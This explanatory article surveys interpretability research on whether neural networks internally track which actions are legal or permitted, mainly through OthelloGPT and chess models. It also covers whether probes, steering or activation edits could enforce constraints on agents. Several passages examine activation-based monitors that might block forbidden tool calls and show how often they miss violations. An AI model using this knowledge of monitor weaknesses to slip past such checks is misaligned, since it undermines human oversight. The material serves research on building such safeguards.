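# How neural networks represent which actions are allowed, and whether those representations can enforce constraints

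## Allowed actions, internal representations and enforcement: the basic ideas

A neural network that plays a game, controls a robot or operates software repeatedly chooses from a set of actions. Some of these actions are not allowed, because the rules of the game exclude a move, a locked door stops the robot, or the user has told the software agent to leave a folder alone. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, look for numbers inside the network that track which actions are allowed. If a network carries an accurate signal that an action is not allowed, engineers might read the signal and block the action, or strengthen the signal so that the network avoids the action on its own. Either would be a form of constraint enforcement, which means preventing disallowed actions even when the model would otherwise choose them.

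Whether a network's internal signal that an action is not allowed could enforce a constraint depends on what it means for the network to "carry" that signal, and on which kind of "not allowed" is meant.

### From input to action

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples. An input such as a board position or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results on. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input, such as the 512 values that the fourth layer of a small game model outputs after the model has processed twenty moves.

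The last layer gives every available action a score. In the model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained to continue records of the board game Othello, there are 60 scores, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

Here z(a) is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all actions b. Three actions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. No finite score gives a probability of exactly zero, so training that lowers an action's score makes the action rarer but doesn't remove it. An action mask, which is an outside list of valid actions, does remove it. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) writes the mask as a 1 or a 0 that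 multiplies each exponential. If the mask removes the top action of the three, the probabilities of the other two rise to about 73 and 27 per cent.

Language models score tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent built on a language model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software executes the call. The model therefore scores an action such as deleting a file token by token, not as a whole, and a signal about whether the deletion is allowed has to affect the score of at least one of those tokens.

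Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions, while the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at one position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Because layers add to the vector, what an early layer adds tends to persist. If layer 3 adds a component that marks a sentence as a prohibition, layer 20 may use it, or the component may go unused.

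### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. To test if a chess model's activations encode whether a certain knight move is legal, a researcher records the activations at thousands of positions and labels each position "legal" or "illegal" for that move. The researcher then fits the probe's weights on some of the positions and checks its predictions on the rest.

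Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random violation above a random non-violation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, but blocking actions also requires a threshold, and the number of false alarms at that threshold depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose one action in a thousand breaks a rule, and a threshold catches 90 per cent of violations while flagging 5 per cent of permitted actions. The detector raises about 55 false alarms for every violation it catches.

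A researcher using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't require this. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features. One feature might be active only in passages about erasing data. A person or a model still has to look through those passages to label the feature "erasing data", and the label may be wrong.

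Steering changes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, to change its behaviour. The new activation is h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. For example, an engineer might subtract the average for permitted requests from the average for forbidden ones, then add the result to the agent's activations to try to make it decline more often.

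Ablation means switching off a neuron or a direction to see what depended on it. A researcher might set one neuron of a game model to zero and count illegal moves before and after. Ablating a direction w means subtracting from the activation vector h its component along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

### Impossible, forbidden and harmful actions

A legal or valid action is one that the rules or physics of an environment make possible in the current state. In chess, a rook cannot pass through a pawn, and a chess program will not carry out the attempt. The network can still output that move, but the environment determines what happens as a result. Zabounidis and colleagues note that some environments ignore an invalid action, some penalise it and some block it.

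A permitted action is one that an instruction or policy allows, and a forbidden action may still be possible. For example, an agent with access to a disk can delete a file that its user has told it to keep, because the command is well formed and the software will run it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between access and authorization. In its example, a support agent is allowed to see a customer's occupation to route a request, but the policy bars it from passing that information to a marketing service. A tool call that did so would still fit the tool's format, which doesn't show that the purpose and destination are forbidden.

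Permission also depends on where an instruction comes from. The instruction hierarchy is the rule that system or developer instructions take precedence over user instructions, and that both take precedence over text from tools. An instruction on a web page to empty an archive does not by itself give an agent permission to empty it.

Harm concerns an action's consequences and is separate from both distinctions. An agent that opens a folder against orders may do no damage, while one that deletes a folder at its owner's request may destroy the only copy of the accounts. The literature does not always separate these ideas. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if its preconditions hold and it is safe, so stepping into lava is "invalid" in their sense even though the agent can do it. They do distinguish validity from optimality, since many valid actions are poor choices.

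Designers can sometimes make a forbidden action impossible, which research on societies of software agents calls regimentation. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) contrasts regimentation with mechanisms that react after someone has detected a violation. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) similarly distinguishes regimented norms, which agents cannot break, from regulated norms, which they can break but may be sanctioned for breaking. For example, removing an agent's delete command is regimentation, while leaving the command in place and revoking the agent's account after a misuse is regulation. For language-model agents, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) uses "enforcement" for the response when a plan or action violates a safety property, which may be to block, log or redirect it.

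Regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, according to the 2015 paper. For example, an agent may need the delete command for one file but be under orders not to use it on the next. Internal signals about permission would be most valuable in such cases, where no fixed list of commands can determine whether an action is allowed.

The distinction also determines how far a finding about one kind of action applies to another. Suppose a network trains on game records in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. With k legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/k and every other move zero. Predicting the next move then amounts to identifying the legal moves, and a network that computed legality without using it would predict badly. Records of skilled players add strategy to the task, but they still contain no illegal moves.

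A language model's predictions are not tied to permission in the way a game model's are tied to legality. Deletion commands are ordinary text, and deleting a file may be the quickest way to free the disk space that the user asked for. To prevent the deletion, a signal that it is forbidden has to outweigh everything that favors deleting the file. This signal is also harder to study than legality in chess. A short program can compute which chess moves are legal, but someone has to interpret an instruction to determine which tool calls it allows. Evidence that game models track legality is therefore weak evidence that agents will respect prohibitions.

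### Four questions to ask of every study

1. Is the information readable, so that someone could tell from the activations whether an action is allowed?
2. Does the network use that information when it acts?
3. Does editing the information change behaviour in the intended way, and leave other behaviour alone?
4. Does the information stay accurate under new or hostile inputs?

The last question includes distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model or probe was trained on and those it later receives. This can happen without anyone intending harm, as when a probe fitted on English instructions is applied to French ones.

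A faithful representation is an internal signal that matches the true status of an action and that the network uses when it acts. This definition draws on philosophy. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires information that the system can exploit and that helps cause robust behaviour related to the property. He gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets. An owner who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk can't use that information to navigate. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but drivers don't use it to choose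 their route.

Harding and Yetman disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. Harding includes it because it explains failures, including those that arise when the inputs shift. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would. For enforcement, this example is a good reason to side with Harding. Driving without error on the highways doesn't show that the map is right about the side streets, and a safety signal fails at its purpose if it marks a forbidden action as permitted in an untested situation.

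### What each kind of study can settle

Probing tests whether a property can be read from a network's activations. Harding explains the reasoning in terms of information theory. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. If half of all actions are legal, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about legality.

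A linear probe that succeeds shows that the information is present, but one that fails may have missed information stored in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A more flexible probe may succeed only because it has learned to compute the property itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score is weak evidence that the network represents the property.

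Even a sound probe result does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that some researchers have read a good score as a sign of quality and others as a sign that information is easy to extract. Some also took linear probes to reveal features that the original model uses, but that does not follow. When a prompt contains the words "do not delete any files", its activations will carry traces of those words because they are part of the input, so a probe can detect the prohibition whether or not any later layer acts on it. The probe may not even be detecting the prohibition. If every forbidden request in its training set mentions deletion, the probe can score well by detecting deletion alone, and only a test with permitted deletions and other kinds of forbidden request will expose this. *Use and usability* (2026),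 which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, argues that information formatted for decoding may not count as a representation if the rest of the system never receives it.

Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information. They can ablate the information and check whether behaviour gets worse, or copy the relevant part of the activations from one input into the processing of another and check whether behaviour changes to match the first input. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's weights alone cannot show whether the network uses the information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes decodability from causal use, in models that process nested brackets.

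Interventions can also be ambiguous. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues stress. If behaviour gets worse, the ablation may have damaged something else represented along the same direction. Harding's standard therefore requires an edit to reduce the information available to every plausible simple probe and leave the activations otherwise unchanged. Steering raises the same doubt, because a push along one direction can shift several features at once. An agent that deletes fewer files after steering might have become more obedient or merely less active, so one has to check that it still performs permitted deletions.

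A training comparison compares the behaviour and the content of the activations of networks that differ in one respect, such as whether an action mask was used during training. It can show that a training method causes a signal to form or behaviour to improve, but not that the signal improved the behaviour, because a change in training alters many weights at once. The comparison also needs repeated runs from different random starting points, since chance differences may otherwise be mistaken for effects of the method.

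Stress tests expose a network to unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A single failure refutes a claim of reliability, but a pass covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The tests are more informative when the researcher records the network's internal signal along with its action. An agent might delete a protected file because its activations represented the deletion as permitted, or even though they represented it as forbidden. An outside monitor reading that signal could have stopped the deletion only in the second case.

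Researchers who observe deployed agents see them act on real tasks with real consequences, but usually cannot access their activations or control the conditions. Behaviour alone is also not enough to identify its cause. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route, who may have consulted a map, tried every road, or turned right at each corner out of habit. Similarly, an agent that has deleted no protected file in a month may be following its instructions, or it may have had no task in which deleting one would have helped.

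## Reading legality from models that play board games

Board games avoid several of these difficulties because researchers can check every move against the rules and record every activation of a small model on as many positions as they like. Much of the research on reading legality from activations has used OthelloGPT, the Othello model from Li and colleagues.

### The rules of Othello

Black and White take turns placing discs on a board with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each new disc must outflank at least one opposing disc. This means that an unbroken line of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, has to run from the new disc to another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the discs in that line to their own colour. A player who can't outflank anything misses a turn, and a player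 who can must move. Black goes first, from this position in the centre of the board:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | |
| **4** | | white | black | |
| **5** | | black | white | |
| **6** | | | | |

Black may play D3, because the white disc on D4 would then lie between black discs on D3 and D5. Black can't play D4, which is occupied. A1 is empty, but Black can't play there either, because a disc there would outflank nothing. E3 is also illegal for Black, but White could play there on its turn, because the black disc on E4 would then lie between white discs on E3 and E5.

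After Black plays D3, the disc on D4 turns black. White can now legally play C3, because the diagonal from C3 runs through the black disc on D4 to a white disc on E5. Someone who remembered who placed each disc but ignored the flips would think D4 was still white and miss this move. Finding the legal moves late in a game therefore requires keeping track of dozens of flips.

### OthelloGPT and its internal board

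Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games made up of randomly chosen legal moves. Its input is only a list of squares, such as "D3, C3, C4", with no description of the board, colours or rules and no marker for missed turns. On games outside the training set, the model's top-scoring move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the same network before training. A version trained on championship games did much worse. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

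Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they misclassified on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network. The researchers concluded that OthelloGPT computes the board but doesn't store it in a linear form.

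That conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes correctly classified more than 99 per cent of squares in the later layers.

The labels matter because the players alternate. Suppose one direction in the activations is positive when the disc on D4 belongs to the player about to move. A positive value then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for "black" has to give this direction the same weight on every turn, so it can't adjust for whose turn it is, but a nonlinear probe can. The relative code also suits the task because the pattern for outflanking is the same for both players: an empty square,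 then one or more "yours" discs, then a "mine" disc.

Emptiness is easy for the network to compute, since a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9 per cent after it. Colour is harder to compute, because a transformer with eight layers can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time, as a program would. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network combines many rough local rules instead. For example, when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule in the first two layers marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule ignores who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. In *Exploring how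 OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar proposes that attention also copies each disc's colour from earlier moves, and reports mild evidence against single neurons carrying out neat rules.

A full set of linear probes for the board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) builds these directions from one set of vectors for squares and another for states. The resulting probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with a little over half as many parameters as the linear probe, which suggests that the directions for "mine" on D4 and "mine" on G7 share a component.

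### What the list of moves already gives away

Part of the 99 per cent accuracy is easy to achieve, because most squares are empty early in a game and a disc that nobody has flipped still has the colour of the player who placed it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a classifier could predict the board from a summary of the moves, without OthelloGPT's activations. The fullest summary records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did so and how many moves ago. In effect, it describes the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped.

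Garg then compared linear classifiers that used this summary, OthelloGPT's activations, or both:

| Input to the linear classifier | Accuracy on black/white/empty | Accuracy on mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the moves | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |

With absolute colours, the activations do slightly worse than the summary of the moves, and adding them to the summary brings no improvement. Measured against Garg's baseline, the linear probe of Li and colleagues is not evidence of an internal board, even though it beat a random network. With relative labels, however, the activations raise accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and the summary mainly lacked information about the flips.

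Garg expresses such comparisons as a share of the possible improvement:

share = (probe score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The highest possible accuracy for Othello is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. The linear probe for relative labels achieves about 93 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline. A nonlinear probe for absolute colours, with an accuracy of 0.892, achieves 45 per cent of the possible improvement over the best baseline from Garg's classifiers. These shares depend on how much the baseline includes. Adding rough guesses about which discs had flipped would raise the baseline's score and lower the network's share.

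The same check matters for language models, whose prompts often state the property that a probe is meant to detect. Garg reanalysed published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, scored 0.97 on Spanish translations, while a classifier based on wording scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing. A probe for forbidden actions would need to pass a similar test, in which wording alone does not reveal the answer.

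### From the board to the legal moves

Which moves are legal depends on the game's rules as well as the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) separates the rule that updates the board after a move from the rule that decides which moves are valid on a given board. In one of its variants, a move is valid if it is next to any disc of the player's own colour. In Othello's opening position, that rule would let Black play E3, which is next to the black disc on E4.

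Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of two such games. The directions that encoded the board were very similar for the most similar pair of games, and similar after a rotation for pairs that differed more. A separate mechanism in the middle layers tracked which game's rules applied, so someone who had decoded the board perfectly would still need this second signal to know which moves the network would favour.

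In ordinary Othello, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, such as "D3 empty, D4 yours, D5 mine". Each square has between 15 and 18 of them. Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that responded almost exclusively to one or more patterns for a single square. In layers 3 to 6, switching off such a neuron lowered the probability of its square by 1.5 per cent on average and barely changed the probabilities of other squares. In the last layer, however, it raised the probability of the neuron's square by 15 per cent on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these last-layer neurons lower the probability of moves that have already received too much support, since equal probabilities for all legal moves best fit the training data.

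Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such neurons. They fitted a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board. Each prediction uses at most four successive yes-or-no questions, such as whether D4 is "yours" or whether the last move flipped D5. In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

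A tree might fit a neuron well even if the neuron had no effect on the model's moves, so Singh and colleagues tested the neurons by ablation. For each square, they chose two patterns that would make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. For H3, these could be "G4 yours, F5 mine" and "G3 yours, F3 mine". They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with control positions that contained only the other. If the trees are right, the model's probability for H3 should fall mainly in the first group.

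It did, although the effect was far from complete. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

| Effect on the square's score or probability | Positions with the targeted pattern | Positions with the control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the score before softmax | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
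| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

When Singh and colleagues included the squares near the centre, the contrast was weaker, with 5.8 per cent of targeted cases and 1.5 per cent of control cases falling below the 1 per cent mark. They suspect those squares share more of their neurons.

In about two-thirds of the targeted cases, then, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability. In one example, the score of a legal move dropped from 8.6 to 4.0, but the illegal squares scored around 2.2, so the move still ranked above all of them. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms, not captured by their trees, also help to predict legal moves. A simpler explanation for part of the shortfall may be that their filter excluded positions with the control pattern but not those where the square was legal along a third line, and in those positions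 its probability should have stayed high.

But other evidence suggests that the model also uses additional mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model's top moves often matched the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares first became decodable. At that stage of the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to identify legal moves from which squares are empty and a few cues about the neighbouring discs, without using the full board.

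A second copy of the board is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues took the activations after layer 5, removed the directions their probes used, and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, the level of random guessing among three labels. The test would have detected a second linear copy but could have missed a nonlinear one.

The rule-like neurons matter a great deal as a group. When Singh and colleagues deleted whole layers of them, the model became much worse at predicting legal moves, especially without those in layers 5 and 6. Accuracy stayed high when they replaced the neurons' activations with the decision trees' predictions. The single-square results are more relevant to enforcement. An engineer could try to stop OthelloGPT from playing H3 by switching off neurons that support the move, but the move would usually keep a substantial probability,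 whereas an action mask would rule it out completely.

### Detecting illegal moves

OthelloGPT occasionally makes illegal moves when it samples from its probabilities rather than taking the top-scoring move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) generated 1,000 games this way, and 885 stayed legal throughout. At 58 moves per game, this is roughly one illegal move in every 500. They also added up the small probabilities that the model gave to illegal moves as each game went on. By this measure, the chance of at least one illegal move rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58. This is lower than the 11.5 per cent of games that actually contained one, partly because it averages only over games that were still legal at that point.

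They divide violations into three kinds, and all three are possible on Black's first turn. D4 breaks the rule that a disc must go on an empty square, A1 breaks the rule that it must outflank at least one opposing disc, and E3 would be legal only on the opponent's turn. OthelloGPT can't propose D4 because it has no score for the four central squares, so it can break the empty-square rule only by repeating a move already made in the game.

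To train probes for legality, Cao and colleagues took positions from 800 legal games and replaced only the next move with an illegal one. They ran OthelloGPT on each version and recorded the layer-5 activation at that move. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89 per cent. A second probe, which classified each move as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

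Moves to occupied squares were the hardest to identify, even though a program could find every one of them by searching the move list for a repeated entry. OthelloGPT probably didn't learn to flag illegal moves, because its training games contained none and flagging them would never have improved its predictions. The probes may instead be detecting side effects of an input that doesn't fit the network's internal board.

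These probes also cannot forecast a violation, only recognise one, because they read the activation after the move has entered the network. A forecast has to come from the preceding position, where OthelloGPT's output scores already provide one by giving legal moves similar probabilities and illegal moves almost none. Recognising a violation can still be useful if there is a delay before the action takes effect. For example, a monitor could read a software agent's activations after the model has written a tool call but before the surrounding software runs it.

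A more serious limitation for enforcement is that the researchers swapped in the illegal moves in these tests. When OthelloGPT chooses an illegal move, its internal representation of the board may be wrong, and the move may look consistent with it. A probe that detects clashes between moves and that representation could then miss the violations the model is prone to commit.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves, only a set of legal games for comparison. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next. If z(t) is the layer-5 activation at move t, the length of the step is

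d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

Typical lengths vary over the course of a game, so the detector compares each one with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) for the same move number in legal games:

g(t) = (μ(t) − d(t)) / σ(t)

An unusually short step gives a high value of g. The final score compares the four moves that start at t with the four moves before it:

S(t) = √2 × [average of g from t to t+3 − average of g from t−4 to t−1]

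For example, if g averages 0.5 over the later four moves and −0.1 over the earlier four, S is about 0.85. The formula includes three moves after the suspicious one, so its result arrives even later than the probe's.

S had an AUROC of about 0.68 on 500 games with one substituted move each. Its AUROC was highest for moves that outflanked nothing, at about 0.76, and lowest for moves to occupied squares, at about 0.60. Cao and colleagues also tried measuring the overall size of the activation and the angle between successive steps, but neither did as well on the raw activations. They do not claim to know why illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps.

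Sparse autoencoders improved the detector somewhat. Cao and colleagues computed the step length from the autoencoder's feature activations instead of the raw activations, and compared eight types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.75, which is probably a little too high because they picked it by its score on the same 500 games. The supervised probe reached 0.94, so the layer-5 activations hold much more information about violations than step length captures.

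Neither version of the detector would be practical for blocking moves. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, the version that uses raw activations catches 66 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 32 per cent of legal moves. If it did equally well on OthelloGPT's own mistakes, with one move in 500 being illegal, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every violation it caught.

### Chess, and what decoding leaves open

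Othello has only one type of piece, and the standard OthelloGPT learned from random play. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether similar results hold for chess and for games between people. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, recorded in standard chess notation and split into single characters. Linear probes then classified each square as empty or holding one of 12 pieces (six types for each player). The probes classified 99.1 per cent of squares correctly for the 8-layer model and 99.6 per cent for the 16-layer model, compared with about 75 per cent for networks with random weights. The models' moves were legal 99.6 and 99.8 per cent of the time, respectively.

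Per-square accuracy overstates how well a probe reads a whole position. With 64 squares, 99.1 per cent accuracy leaves an average of about 0.6 errors per board, and a single error can change which moves are legal, as when the probe misses a pawn that blocks a rook. Some rules also depend on earlier moves. A king that has moved can't castle, even if it has returned to its original square, so knowing where every piece stands isn't enough to determine whether castling is legal.

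A program outside the network could still use a decoded board to enforce the rules. It would read the board from the activations and block any illegal move, whether or not the network itself used that board. In Othello and chess this would be pointless, because the program could compute the board from the list of moves without error. The approach would only be worthwhile where no program can compute the state exactly, and there it would carry over the network's mistakes.

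To avoid disallowed moves, the network itself has to act on the information that a probe decodes, and high decoding accuracy doesn't guarantee that it does. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had a program play against them. In one test, the program always picked the legal move that made the probe's decoding of the board least accurate. If the model relied on the decoded board, this should have caused many illegal moves. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 54 per cent of its games against this opponent, but in 67 per cent against an opponent that moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their models.

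Their probes, however, read the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. In Karvonen's 8-layer model, the board was easiest to decode at layer 6, and a network might well use the board there and retain only a trace of it at the end. To find out whether a network uses its representation of the board, researchers have to change that representation at the layers where the network could use it and see whether its moves change too, as they do in OthelloGPT.

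## Editing the internal board or maze to change which moves a model makes

An editing experiment begins with a fact that a probe can read from the activations, such as who owns the disc on D4. The researcher pauses the network partway through processing an input, changes the activations so that the probe reads a different owner, and then lets the network finish and score its moves. A program that implements the rules computes which moves would be legal on the altered board. If the network's top moves match the legal moves on the altered board rather than those on the real one, the network was using the information the researcher changed.

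After Black opens an Othello game with D3, White can legally play C3, E3 or C5. If an edit to the network's internal board then turns the disc on D4 from black to white, C3 becomes illegal because the next disc on its diagonal is now white. D2, D6 and F4 become legal because a straight line from each runs through one black disc to the white disc on D4. E3 and C5 stay legal. A network that uses its internal board should therefore drop C3 and add the three new squares, even though the list of moves it received hasn't changed.

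No real game can reach that altered board, because Black's first move always flips a disc and leaves White with only one. Unreachable boards are a demanding test because the network can't have memorised the right answer from its training games.

### Writing a false board into OthelloGPT

Li and colleagues introduced this design along with their nonlinear probes. To make an edit, they held a trained probe fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps:

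new x = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the step size. They changed the activations only at the latest move, but repeated the edit at five successive layers, from the fourth to the last.

Editing a single layer has some effect, but less than editing several. In one example, researchers changed the disc on C4, and a probe on the next layer read the original colour again. The change persisted only after they also edited later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a 2025 paper, suggests that the original colour returns because attention still reads the unedited activations at earlier moves, which carry information about the real board.

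Li and colleagues tested 1,000 reachable and 1,000 unreachable boards. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. Editing reduced the average on reachable boards from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one illegal move in every 17 tests. On unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

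Once Nanda and colleagues had found the linear code for "mine" and "yours", they could make the same edits by adding a vector to the residual stream. They also tried erasing discs, undoing flips from the latest move, and editing positions from the second half of the game:

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
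| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtract the "just flipped" direction for one disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Edit a board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

In the last row, editing the internal board still changes OthelloGPT's moves late in the game. If the model uses a shortcut to find legal moves at that stage, the shortcut must work alongside the board rather than replace it.

Many changes to a board leave the legal moves the same, so including them as test cases could make such results look better than they are. Lee and colleagues therefore keep only altered boards whose legal moves differ from those of the original.

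Edits can also show which squares matter to a given move. Li and colleagues changed each square of the internal board in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random legal games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as expected if the choice of move also depends on strategy.

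These edits succeed partly because squares in ordinary Othello games can hold either colour. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares models of Othello under different rules, including a version in which discs never flip. In that version, a new disc must still outflank an opposing one, so the discs always form a fixed checkerboard and each square only holds one colour. A probe still decodes the board at every step, but every attempt to edit a disc's colour fails to produce the right moves.

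According to the researchers, the training games never showed how the rules would treat a disc of the other colour on a given square, so the model had no reason to represent colour separately from location. A similar problem could arise with permissions. If every forbidden folder in an agent's training data had the same name, a probe might read "forbidden" accurately, yet the network might have no separate signal for permission that an engineer could change.

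### Removing pieces from a chess model's board

Counting errors among the top N moves doesn't measure how much probability the network still gives to disallowed moves. That probability matters for enforcement because an agent that samples its actions will sometimes take an unlikely one. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured it in chess. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games. Each move consists of two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination, as in "e2e4".

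Their measure, legal move probability mass, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could form part of a legal move:

P(y | B) = Σ y(v), summed over every token v that is legal on board B

Here y(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. On the real board, the unedited model scores 0.997, so it gives almost no probability to illegal moves.

For each test, Davis and colleagues found the square the model was most likely to move a piece from, then erased that piece from the model's internal board. In one case the model was about to move a bishop from c1 to h6. They subtracted the probe's direction for "white bishop on c1", scaled to half the length of the normalised activation, and the model chose to move a knight from g1 to f3 instead. Far smaller edits did little, and edits ten times as large made the model output nonsense.

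Across about 498,000 edits, moves that were legal on the altered board received an average of 0.888 of the probability. Davis and colleagues call this an 88 per cent success rate, but it is an average share of probability, not the share of edits that worked. A model sampling from those probabilities would pick an illegal token about one time in nine.

Edits based on sparse autoencoders scored about 41 per cent, about the same as with no edit (41.0 per cent). The unedited score is this high because the model puts only about 60 per cent of its probability on its most probable move, which becomes illegal when the piece is removed, and its other moves mostly remain legal. Measured from this baseline, the linear probes achieved about 81 per cent of the possible improvement, while the autoencoders achieved almost none.

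Davis and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders learned features that were useful for reconstructing activations but didn't correspond to pieces and squares. Probes that read the board through the autoencoders also got at most 88 per cent of squares right, compared with 95 per cent for probes on the activations themselves.

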